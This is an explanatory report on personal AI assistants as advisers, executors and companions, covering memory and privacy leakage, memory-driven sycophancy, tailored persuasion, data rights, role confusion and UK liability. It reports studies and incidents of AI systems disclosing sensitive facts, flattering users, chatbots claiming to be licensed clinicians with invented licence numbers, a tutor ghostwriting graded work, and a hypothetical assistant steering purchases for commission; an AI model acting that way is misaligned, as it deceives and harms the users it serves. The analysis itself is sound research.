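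*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, with an average of 147 stored facts each. The models wrote messages for about 45 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or asking for a medical appointment. The paper measured violations, the share of sensitive facts that a model revealed at least once to someone who shouldn't have them. It also measured completeness, the share of necessary facts that the model included.

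| Model | Violations over five runs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69.1% figure includes any fact disclosed in at least one task or run, so it isn't the share of messages that contained a leak. Small risks therefore add up. A fact with a 2% chance of leaking in any one message has about a 55% chance of leaking at least once in 40. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The facts it leaked differed from run to run, so checking one draft would tell a user little about the next.

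The models could usually identify the relevant area of life, but not which details within it were relevant. Telling them to protect privacy made them share either nearly everything or nearly nothing. One weakness of the test is that GPT-5 itself judged which disclosures were inappropriate, though the researchers kept only cases where the judgements under three simulated attitudes to privacy agreed.

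Training can make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to be helpful that discloses an inheritance dispute in a visa application without being asked.

Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system, rather than the agent using it, should protect the user's information. An agent trying to finish a task will use whatever helps, and if several agents share one memory, the information is only as safe as the least careful agent keeps it. In their experiments, a separate check on each note before the agent saw it reduced inappropriate disclosure but also made the agent less helpful.

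### Advisers: better history, more agreement

An adviser that remembers its user takes warfarin can warn against ibuprofen. Some of the donated ChatGPT health conversations looked safe to an AI judge until it saw the user's history, so memory could prevent a lot of bad advice.

Personalisation can also make the advice more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile drawn from it.

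| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with whole history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts. If so, providers could easily reduce the effect by rewording the instruction. Some models also became more agreeable after reading long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, which personalisation can't explain.

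In a separate test of political explanations, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini moved closer to a student's politics only when they could infer those politics accurately. The study used a simple method to build profiles, and commercial products may build better ones.

Memory can also make a model's answers to factual questions less accurate. Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user saying they learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. With the remark in memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. The user doesn't have to repeat the belief for this to happen, so someone who asks a neutral question may get their own old mistake back as if it were independent confirmation.

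Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for two kinds of failure. In the first, a memory about one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another, such as when a note about their schooling affects an answer about their health. The median failure rate was 53%. In the second, a stored belief biases the answer to a neutral question, and the median failure rate was about 97%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% of the time on the first and 59% on the second.

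These rates exaggerate the danger in everyday use because the researchers used an automated search to find the notes and questions most likely to cause trouble. They also ran each test three times and counted it as a failure if any reply failed. A model with a 53% failure rate on this measure gives a bad reply 22% to 53% of the time, depending on whether its failures are spread evenly across tests or concentrated in a few.

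The obvious remedy is to show the model fewer memories, but this loses useful ones too:

| Notes the model receives | Unrelated memory distorts answer | Sycophancy | Fails to make full use of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 88% | About 20% |
| Only those very similar to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Those another model selects | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

A memory's similarity to a question is a poor guide to its relevance. A question about back pain isn't very similar to a note about warfarin, so a strict similarity filter would remove the one memory that could prevent a bleed. Models did better when instructed to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's opinions as facts than when instructed to ignore memories by default.

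### Interlocutors: being remembered

A companion that has stored the story of the forgotten birthday can ask a week later whether the sister has phoned. The man tells it more, which gives it more to ask about next time. Kirk and colleagues list a stronger emotional connection as a benefit of personalisation, and unhealthy attachment and the disclosure of sensitive information as the corresponding risks.

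*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises studies of ChatGPT's memory. These find that users value being remembered but also feel some strain on their privacy, and only partly know what the product has stored. Such studies can't easily show how much attachment the memory causes, because people who are already attached talk more and so give the product more to remember.

Memory also makes it harder for a user to get a fresh response. Without memory, a user who has come to believe that her colleagues are plotting against her can get one by opening a new conversation. If the assistant has saved the plot as a fact about her life, the new conversation starts from that belief. But memory can protect people too. A companion that remembers a user mentioning suicide last month has a reason to take a later vague remark seriously, and one that remembers his plan to visit his sister can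 encourage him to go.

### Does tailoring make persuasion stronger?

The two best-known experiments on tailored persuasion seem to disagree. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a set topic online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds that a participant would move towards its side by 81%, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. That increase would turn a 50% chance into about 64%. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by only about a fifth, which could have been due to chance.

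Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much 19 models changed the opinions of almost 77,000 people in the UK across 707 political issues. Strong models typically shifted opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and personalisation added about 0.4 points. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%.

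The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The 81% figure comes from comparing personalised GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. The odds were about 1.5 times as high for GPT-4 with the personal details as for GPT-4 without them (1.81 ÷ 1.2), but this estimate is very uncertain because only about 150 people debated each version. The larger study measured the effect of tailoring directly and much more precisely.

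The debates also had a fixed format of opening, rebuttal and conclusion, which left GPT-4 little chance to learn about its opponent except from the profile. In the larger study, people chatted freely, so even a model with no profile could respond to the opinions and objections they raised. Much of the persuasion in that study also came from factual claims, and knowing someone's age or party adds little to such claims.

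The larger study is therefore the better guide to political conversations in which the model has basic personal details, and it suggests that tailoring adds little. Neither study gave a model months of private conversations or tested whether personal data helps a provider choose whom to approach and when. The late-night offer to the unemployed woman could work because of its timing, even if its wording were the same as everyone else's.

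### The benefits and limits of personalisation

Kirk and colleagues argue for personalisation on the grounds that very few people set an assistant's norms. They cite a system that described mainly Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A personalised assistant could draw on the user's own culture, adapt to a disability or a dialect, and need fewer instructions. It could also give users more control over a technology whose defaults are otherwise fixed in advance.

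Many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. People may come to depend on an assistant that is very useful to them. An assistant that respects their outlook may confirm their prejudices, and if it does this for millions of people, society may become more divided. Personalising an assistant also takes work. People poorly served by the defaults have to do more of it, and the provider benefits without paying them.

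One recommendation is to allow personalisation within limits, using a hierarchy of rules based on risk. Kirk and colleagues set out such a hierarchy in 2023, in which the law fixes the outer limits, the provider may add narrower ones, and users adjust the assistant within both. This works well when a user wants abusive or dangerous output, but less well against sycophancy or dependence, because no single reply breaks a rule and the user may have asked for the behaviour that harms them.

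### Rights over memories and profiles

Under UK data protection law, people can ask for a copy of the personal data an assistant stores about them, including inferences, and have mistakes corrected. In many circumstances they can also have the data deleted. If they object to its use for direct marketing, including related profiling, the provider must stop.

Deleting a fact is hard because related facts may remain. If the woman deletes the note about her job, another note may still say that she has been short of money since March. The tests by Goel and colleagues include 100 scenarios with chains of related facts. They check whether the assistant can recall a fact before and after the user asks to delete it, and an assistant gets no credit for "forgetting" something it never knew. Other scenarios check whether an assistant can fully report what it has stored and where it came from. Assistants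 that scored high on recalling facts did not always score high on letting users control them.

A fact is even harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that ten large developers had changed their data practices after scrutiny by the ICO. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) says that some of these were promises of future changes, including better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO accepts that there is still no settled way for people to have their details removed from a model that has already learned from them.

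Agents complicate the other rights too. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that when agents pass data among themselves and their tools, people can't always see where it goes.

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) applies existing law to advertising that uses language models and agents. Its central finding is that the technology creates no new set of data protection requirements, though it can change how organisations need to apply the existing ones. A business remains responsible for how it uses personal data when an agent runs its campaign, and it needs evidence of what its suppliers do, beyond a contractual promise.

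The report's discussion of inference matters most for assistants. An advertising system can combine someone's conversations with their behaviour to infer things they never said and wouldn't expect it to work out. If the unemployed woman asks about sleep, money and loneliness, the system might infer that she is depressed. That inference would be health data, which the law protects more strictly, even though she never mentioned her health. The ICO also says people need to be able to recognise an advertisement and understand how their prompts, past interactions or inferred interests affected it. It sees possible benefits too, because some new designs use less detailed data or involve fewer companies.

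These rights reveal much more about what a provider knows than about how it uses that knowledge. A customer whose assistant booked the more expensive of two hotels could obtain her whole profile, including a note that she doesn't compare prices. But she couldn't find out that users without that note got the cheaper hotel, because she has no right to see their data.

### Leaving with one's history

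The more an assistant has learned about its user, the more the user loses by switching to a rival. The CMA warned of this lock-in and considers portability necessary for a dynamic market, because closed systems would protect established providers from competition. It also points to smart data schemes, which let customers authorise one business to pass their data to another.

How much a user can take depends on the form of personalisation:

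| Form | Can the user see it? | Can the user remove it? | Can the user take it to a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen settings | Yes | Yes | Usually, by entering them again |
| Stored memories | Often, as a list of notes | Often, though related notes may remain | Yes, as text |
| Inferred profile | Perhaps only by a formal request | Sometimes, by a formal request | Often not |
| Connected accounts | Yes | Yes, but copied data may remain | Yes, by connecting them again |
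| Training on feedback | Hardly | Unresolved | No |

The legal right to portability covers data that a person has given a provider, which regulators take to include records of their activity, such as a search history. It generally doesn't cover what the provider has inferred from that data. The woman could therefore take her conversations but not the conclusions that she prefers morning flights and gives up on long forms. A rival could draw the same conclusions from her conversations if it could read the file and she were willing to hand them all over.

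That willingness is an obstacle because moving a complete history creates a second copy of it. A file sent to give a new assistant the user's travel preferences may also contain her diagnosis and her brother's debts, and her brother hasn't agreed to any of this. A better export would let her choose what to send, for example travel preferences but not health or family matters. The models in *CIMemories* were poor at making such choices, so she might have to check the selection herself.

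Data portability helps users least with companions. A rival companion can import every note about a user's childhood, divorce and sister, and still speak in a different voice. A user who thinks of his companion as a particular someone would miss that companion even if the new one had all the notes.

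## Assistants that hold several roles at once

Some people who come to see an assistant as an individual first used it for practical questions. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) interviewed a man who turned to ChatGPT for general medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition. Over time, he also confided in it and looked to it for emotional support.

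Suppose a father uses the assistant one evening to send the school a form about his son's medicine. He then asks whether the boy can skip a dose before a football match, and a few minutes later he writes that he lies awake frightened. Within a quarter of an hour the assistant has acted, advised and conversed, and nothing on the screen has marked the changes in role. The first-effect test can still classify each reply, but it can't put the product in one class.

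Users can also be mistaken about an assistant's role from the start. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents, and in 88 of them people didn't know they were dealing with an AI or what role it was playing. In 63 of these, the confusion arose from what the agent claimed about itself. Therapy chatbots on Meta's AI Studio, for example, claimed to be licensed clinicians and made up licence numbers. In the other 25, it was unclear what role the agent was acting in or on whose authority. The collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how common such confusion is.

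### Manzini's role-based framework

In *Advancing Contextual Appropriateness in Personal AI Agents*, Arianna Manzini of Google DeepMind proposes a standard for assistants that combine roles such as companion, therapist and career adviser. She argues that developers often give a model a single "assistant" persona, which leaves it prone to behaviour that harms particular users in particular contexts. She says an assistant should instead pick the right role at the right time, keep to the limits of that role, and change role when the purpose of the conversation changes.

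The framework's abstract names three failures without defining them, but each corresponds naturally to one of these demands:

- **Role misidentification** means taking up a role that doesn't match what the user wants. The father writes that he is frightened, and the assistant replies with survival statistics.
- **Role brittleness** means keeping to a role in ordinary exchanges but breaking its limits under pressure. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that says it offers medical information only, then names a probable diagnosis and a specific course of drugs.
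- **Role spillover** means that behaviour or trust belonging to one role carries over into another. After half an hour of comforting the father, the assistant is still soothing him when he asks again about skipping the dose, and it tells him not to worry.

It is hard to prevent an assistant from misidentifying the role a user wants, because the subject of the conversation doesn't settle it. When Jayasiriwardene and colleagues let people adjust a chatbot's personality, participants moved towards a more servant-like helper for reflective tasks, where the researchers had expected them to want a guide.

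Trust, like behaviour, may carry over from one role to another. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who all spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Replika users reported much more emotional trust, such as being willing to admit their worst mistakes (5.7 against 4.0 on the same scale). But the two groups trusted their chatbot's competence about equally, for example by taking its advice about school or work (4.6 against 4.5). Replika users ranked "advisor" second among 16 possible roles for their chatbot, behind "friend".

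Replika users trusted the advice of a product sold for companionship about as much as others trusted the advice of a product sold for practical work. The friendship may have produced some of that trust, but Replika users also had more positive attitudes to AI in general, so they may have been more trusting to begin with.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) examines how far people are likely to apply the norms of human relationships to AI systems in similar roles. It warns that systems trained on human conversation may learn those norms and exploit them. People trust a friend's recommendation, for instance, partly because friends don't usually earn a commission. If an assistant that acts as a friend also recommends a mattress, its user may trust the recommendation as much as a friend's, even if the provider earns a commission on the sale.

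Distrust can spread too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. If the same happens between the roles of one assistant, a user who sees it bungle a restaurant booking could ignore its sound warning about a medicine.

### From practical use to attachment

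The clearest accounts of drift come from people who ended up in a relationship with a chatbot. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) examines 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship had developed unintentionally from practical use, while in 6.5% the user had deliberately looked for a companion. Members mentioned relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems more often (36.7%) than with Character.AI (2.6%) or Replika (1.6%), though Replika's users also have their own forum.

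A language model labelled these posts, and a second model given the same task agreed with it only moderately, so the percentages are rough. The posts also don't measure how often practical use leads to attachment, because people who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and didn't become attached had no reason to join the forum.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which covers a broader forum, found posts about therapy and emotional attachment from as early as March 2023. They became much more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Of the 2,052 users who posted about therapy, at most 446 (22%) also posted about companionship. Many people apparently use ChatGPT for one of these purposes without moving on to the other, although some may have moved on without posting about it.

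Manoli and colleagues found that some ChatGPT and Replika users turned to the same assistant for both practical and emotional purposes. Of the 15 ChatGPT users they interviewed, 13 used it mainly as a practical tool, but about a third had also found an emotional side to it. One had started confiding in it after moving to a city where he knew nobody. Several ChatGPT users avoided emotional conversations because they feared becoming dependent. Of the 15 Replika users, 14 used it mainly for company, but about half also got practical help, such as with writing or learning a language.

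Emotional conversations seem to make up a small share of ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed about 4.5 million conversations with automated tools that kept individual conversations private. It classed 2.9% as emotional or personal, most of them requests for advice or coaching, and less than 0.5% as companionship or role play. Longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the user hadn't come for that.

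Anthropic didn't follow individual users, so its data can't show drift. If the father has 30 conversations about medicine in spring and ten about his fear in summer, the data contains 40 unconnected conversations. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* describes a later Anthropic analysis, which found that about 6% of one million conversations sought personal advice. The two analyses counted different things, so this isn't evidence that emotional use has doubled. The later one included personal finance, for example, which made up 11% of the advice conversations.

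### Measuring the role an assistant performs

Sociologists distinguish a prescribed role, which is what someone is supposed to do, from an enacted role, which is what they actually do. The two differed for Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, which was meant to be a supportive companion but acted as a weight-loss coach.

In *AROMA*, Ting, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the enacted role from the conversation alone. They collected 7,515 support conversations in English, Chinese and Japanese from 13 datasets. These covered counselling, peer support and motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The speakers were two people, a person and an AI system, or two AI systems.

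The researchers labelled each of the supporter's turns in two ways. One label recorded whether the supporter was asking, repeating back, acknowledging or advising, and the other whether the turn dealt with feelings or with practical action. This gives eight combinations, which they call role states. Two were too rare to analyse. The other six could produce these replies to someone who feels sick every morning before work:

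| Role state | What the supporter does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Asks about feelings or experiences | "When did that start?" |
| Suggesting | Asks about practical options | "Does your firm have a counsellor?" |
| Reflecting | Gives back what the person said | "So the day goes wrong before you've left the house." |
| Affirming | Offers general support | "That takes real strength." |
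| Reframing | Offers a new way to see it | "Feeling this way doesn't mean you're failing." |
| Directing | Recommends a step | "Ask your manager for different shifts." |

Two people labelled a sample by hand, and a language model then labelled the whole collection. On a test set where both people agreed, the model matched them 81% of the time on the first label and 91% on the second.

Human counsellors spent about half their turns exploring, while human peers spent 42% of theirs affirming. AI supporters concentrated on exploring and did much less reflecting. Human counsellors reflected about 44 times for every 100 times they explored. The odds ratio of 0.09 that Ting and colleagues report for AI supporters would reduce that to about 4. Supporters changed state from one turn to the next 62% of the time when two people talked, but only 36% of the time when a person talked with an AI system.

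These figures may overstate the difference. AI replies often combine a reflection, some reassurance and a question, but each turn gets only one label, and a turn that ends in a question is likely to count as exploring. The largest dataset labelled as human–AI contains human counsellors' replies to clients whose words a language model had rewritten. If the 36% includes that dataset, it partly describes human supporters.

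The role states are also narrower than the roles in Manzini's framework. An assistant could change from a colleague into a confidant over several months, but if it was exploring the whole time, its role state in AROMA would stay the same.

Ting and colleagues then tried to make an AI supporter behave more like a human one. From the human conversations they estimated

P(next state = *j* | current state = *i*, stage of the conversation)

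In counselling, for example, a human supporter who is exploring moves to reflecting about 30% of the time. Before each reply, software used probabilities like this one to pick a target state at random, then told the model to produce it. The software then classified the actual reply and used its state for the next draw. In 270 simulated conversations comparing this method with two kinds of ordinary instructions, the method brought the mix of states 70–85% closer to the human mix than a plain prompt did. The effect weakened towards the end of the conversations.

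A language model played both sides, so the experiment can't show whether the steered replies helped anyone. The method also copies the variety of human support, but the software chooses the next state without considering the client's words, whereas a counsellor changes approach because of something the client has said. If the client mentions suicide, the software may still prompt the model to offer a new way of seeing the problem.

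An assistant can also fail in its role when every statement it makes is correct. In *Interaction Readiness*, Venkatesh (2026) hand-scored 50 of 937 conversations between students on a university AI course and their chatbot tutor. Venkatesh scored whether the chatbot understood the student's purpose, stayed within a tutor's authority, used a suitable tone, and recovered when the exchange broke down.

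A test of accuracy would probably miss cases where an assistant takes on the wrong role. In one conversation, a student who had to write a short personal response to a documentary about automation gave a chatbot a few notes, and it turned them into a polished response that was ready to submit. The text was accurate, but the chatbot had acted as a ghostwriter when it was supposed to be a tutor. The test would probably catch the mistake in another conversation, where the chatbot read a student's error messages carefully and kept to the point but gave instructions for the wrong version of a software library.

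The chatbot's most common problem was authority, where it failed more often than it passed, usually seriously, and often even when it had correctly identified what the student wanted. Venkatesh doesn't present the results as an estimate of how often AI tutors fail. The sample was small, the model was GPT-4o-mini, and trained raters agreed only about 75% of the time on a subset.

The chatbot's share of the blame is also debatable. Its instructions apparently told it only to be a "helpful assistant", and the course encouraged students to use it without restriction. When one student told it not to complete anything in a notebook and asked for help with one cell at a time, it complied. This suggests it could follow a tutor's limits if someone stated them.

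### Design choices and their costs

A company could build separate products, perhaps one for paperwork, one for health questions and one for companionship. Each would have its own instructions, permissions and tests, and users would know which one they had opened. But people don't always keep to a product's intended role. One woman whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed had two Replikas, a "friend" and a "mentor", and ended up using the mentor almost as a relationship counsellor for her dealings with the friend. A narrow product can also go outside its role without the user pushing it to, as Tessa did. Separate products would also make the father start again with a different one just when he had admitted that he was frightened.

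Another option is for one product to declare each change of role. Ding and colleagues want users to see every such change. They add that a caregiving agent shouldn't become a surveillance system and that an agent acting as an advocate shouldn't invent legal or medical authority. Under *The Narrative Continuity Test*, an assistant should similarly point out when a request conflicts with its declared role. It can do this in one sentence, for example by telling the father that it can explain the leaflet but that only his son's doctor or pharmacist can say whether to skip a dose.

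Declaring a change of role works best when an assistant moves from talking to acting, because using a tool can trigger the notice. When it moves from advice to comfort, it would have to recognise the change from the conversation, which is where assistants misidentify their role. Users would also stop reading frequent notices, as they do with frequent approval screens, and a formal announcement is a cold reply to someone who has just said he can't sleep.

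The third option is a single character that adapts without announcing it. This suits people whose needs change gradually. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of imagined agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine people with memory problems, each with a family caregiver. The healthy participants worried that relying on an agent too early might bring on dementia, but if their memory did fail, they wanted one that had already learned a lot about them. The participants with memory problems thought such an agent might speak up for their wishes when they no longer could. A separate product first used at that stage would have no record of those wishes.

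Spillover is most likely when a single character fills every role, since the same voice comforts, advises and sells. An update for one role also affects the others. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, quotes a user who had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". A new model may write better code but still seem like a different character to such a user.

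Venkatesh's proposal could work with any of these designs. Before release, developers would write down each role's purpose, the limits of its authority, the unclear cases it is likely to meet, and what to do when an exchange breaks down. For example, a tutor could explain and debug but not write graded reflections, and in unclear cases it would offer a structure or partial feedback. This is practical for a tutor, but a general-purpose assistant would need many such specifications and would still have to work out which one applied.

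Strict limits can also make an assistant less useful, sometimes when the user most needs help. Suppose a woman asks an office assistant to improve her resignation letter and adds that nobody will have to worry about her after Friday. An assistant confined to office work might correct the grammar and ignore the remark. Researchers writing in The Tribune argue that whether a chatbot may change the subject when someone reports feeling depressed depends partly on its relationship with that person. A tax adviser could reasonably return to the tax form after a passing remark about a bad week, while a friend who did so would seem callous. But neither should ignore signs of a possible suicide, just as a bank clerk should call an ambulance for a customer who collapses, even though treating the customer isn't the clerk's job.

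Each role could limit what an assistant claims and attempts, while a few duties would apply in every role. The assistant would respond to signs of danger, say plainly what it can't do, and keep talking with the user while directing them to someone who can help. General-purpose products already do some of this. Anthropic found that Claude pushed back on users in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, and that it often referred people in counselling conversations to professionals.

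An office assistant that also watches for users in danger will raise false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations involves real danger, and the assistant recognises 90% of those but also reacts to 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would respond to 90 people in danger and 999 who were not, or about 11 false alarms for each real one. Asking users what they meant will take the 999 a few seconds. Stopping work and showing only a helpline number will annoy many of them, and some of the 90 may close the window.

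## Comparing the risks of the three roles

Researchers identify the risks of assistants mainly by listing possible harms, collecting records of incidents, running experiments with users, and inventing scenarios for lawyers to test against existing law. What each method misses depends partly on the assistant's role.

### How researchers identify risks

An assistant might renew its user's home insurance every year. It always picks an insurer that pays the assistant's provider a commission, although an equally good policy costs £40 less.

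The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published risk frameworks, summarises the work of Gabriel and colleagues as a list of 20 harms. Five concern alignment, safety and misuse, eight concern the relationship between user and assistant, and seven concern society as a whole. One of the 20 is an assistant that influences users for the benefit of its developer or a third party. Such a list helps people avoid overlooking a danger, but this one gives emotional dependence and environmental damage one line each, with no estimate of how likely either is or which products cause it. Gabriel and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap". Most tests examine the model alone, while many of the listed harms arise only when people use it or when many assistants interact.

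Incident records show harms that have happened, including some that nobody predicted. But people report harms that are sudden and visible. The insurance case would probably never appear in an incident record, because the user has a valid policy and no reason to complain. The records also don't show how common a harm is, since ten complaints could come from a thousand users or from a hundred million.

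Experiments can establish cause, because researchers decide at random who gets the biased assistant. But someone has to suspect the bias first, and a month-long experiment would probably end before the insurance came up for renewal. Researchers also can't let participants come to serious harm to count how often it happens.

Lawyers who test a scenario assume the harm has happened and ask what the victim could do about it. This can expose a gap in the law before anyone suffers from it, but it can't show whether the harm is common. The victim's options also depend on details the lawyers invent. For example, the user would have a much better claim if she had asked for the cheapest policy.

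### Four scenarios under English law

The law firm AWO tested four scenarios against the law of England and Wales for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which published the results on 1 December 2025. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports that the study found "no meaningful protection" against the harms of advanced AI assistants. Smakman describes the scenarios, which cover all three roles. The wellbeing assistant and the political companion are interlocutors, the purchasing assistant is an executor, and the legal assistant is an adviser.

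Another group of lawyers has since published a more hopeful reading of the law. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues (July 2026), sets out how existing law applies to unintended harm. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs. The statement isn't binding, but it is useful for judging how each scenario might turn out, because few cases about AI have reached the courts.

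### The wellbeing assistant

This assistant fails to detect signs that its user is getting worse. The user misses a chance for early treatment, comes to depend on the assistant and withdraws from other people.

Medical-device rules cover only products with a medical purpose, and Smakman thinks one marketed for wellbeing or emotional support is unlikely to qualify.

Strict liability, which lets victims claim without proving that anyone was careless, has a similar gap. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the Taskforce's statement, explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI in a physical product but not software supplied on its own. A talking toy could therefore fall under the Act when a phone app running the same model would not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the rules.

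The remaining option is negligence, a claim that the provider carelessly caused the harm. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, while developers of general-purpose models are less exposed. A negligence claim is therefore stronger against the maker of the wellbeing app than against the company whose model it uses.

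The user would still face several obstacles in a negligence claim. English courts generally compensate psychological harm only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness, so loneliness and distress don't count. They are also reluctant to hold anyone liable for failing to help, unless that person had taken on responsibility for the victim. A company that promises its app will look out for users may have taken on that responsibility. Even then, the user would have to show that a referral would probably have prevented the illness, which is hard to prove because many people ignore such advice or wait months for treatment.

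### The purchasing and investing assistant

This assistant makes poor financial decisions for its user, who loses money and also some control over what they buy.

The user's protection depends heavily on what the assistant bought. A business that manages people's investments at its own discretion generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, and customers of an authorised firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. A business that chooses furniture for people does not need that authorisation. If a user loses £300 on an unsuitable fund and another £300 on an overpriced sofa, they may therefore be able to complain to the ombudsman about the fund but have to go to court over the sofa.

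The closest law for ordinary purchases is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which bans unfair commercial practices. According to CMS's *AI shopping agents*, the Act defines a commercial practice widely enough to cover how a provider designs and operates an agent. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), holds businesses responsible for the agents they use with customers. This helps someone misled by a shop's agent more clearly than someone whose own agent chose badly.

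Evidence is the main difficulty. To prove steering, the user needs to know which options the assistant considered and why it rejected some of them. Smakman points out that UK data protection law entitles users only to general information about how a company processes their data, not to an account of how the assistant behaved in a particular case.

The provider may also argue that the user had agreed to the purchase. The DRCF warns that an agent's authority can become unclear as it keeps working after the first instruction. It suggests that permission should expire when the task is done, so that an agent looking for a mortgage stops once the user has one.

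### The legal-advice assistant

A legal centre provides an assistant that helps people on legal aid draft responses to housing or benefits claims. The assistant gives wrong advice, and someone loses income or a benefit they were entitled to.

Much of this work may fall outside the rules for lawyers. The Socio-Legal Studies Association (SLSA) gives the example of Caddy, an AI tool that helps front-line staff at a branch of the charity Citizens Advice. Such a tool can influence decisions about housing, debt and benefits without carrying out any activity that the law reserves for authorised people.

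In the Institute's scenario, the link to a legal centre helps the victim. A&O Shearman explain that if the chatbot appeared to have the centre's authority, a court would probably treat its statements as the centre's own, and would be much less likely to treat them as the developer's. The Taskforce also thinks that a professional who doesn't oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent.

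The victim therefore has a reasonable claim against the centre, which may be a small charity, but a weak one against the company that built the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm.

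Someone who used the same assistant at home, without the centre, would be worse off. English courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's provider owes its users a duty of care for bad advice. Wong writes in *Chatbots duty of care* that existing principles suggest it does, but doubts that a single user would find it worthwhile to sue a company like OpenAI. The user may have nowhere else to complain either. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* reports that almost no standards have been written for consumer legal tools, and that 58% of existing standards are guidance with no means of enforcement.

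The sums involved also discourage claims. When a lawyer's mistake makes a client lose a case, English courts can value that case by its chance of success. A user who had a 40% chance of winning £3,000 would have lost about £1,200, and a solicitor could easily charge more than that to recover it.

### The political companion

This companion gradually makes its user's views more intolerant. This harms the user's ability to form opinions independently, as well as public debate and the people the user has learned to dislike.

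Persuading someone, even of something unpleasant, is generally lawful, so a court would struggle to identify a legal wrong. The Human Rights Act protects freedom of thought, but it binds public authorities rather than private companies. Data protection law gives extra protection to information about political opinions. If the provider had used that information unlawfully, the user might get compensation for the misuse, but not for having changed their mind.

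The Online Safety Act originally didn't help much either, because it regulates search engines and services on which users share content, and neither category clearly covered standalone chatbots (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act has since given ministers a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, with penalties of up to 10% of global revenue (Stephenson Harwood, *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*). In December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing the gap (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

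However, the new power covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit or assist certain offences. A companion that changed someone's politics through a year of lawful remarks would remain outside the rules. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) also records an objection in the House of Lords that the regulator has no duty to deal with individual complaints.

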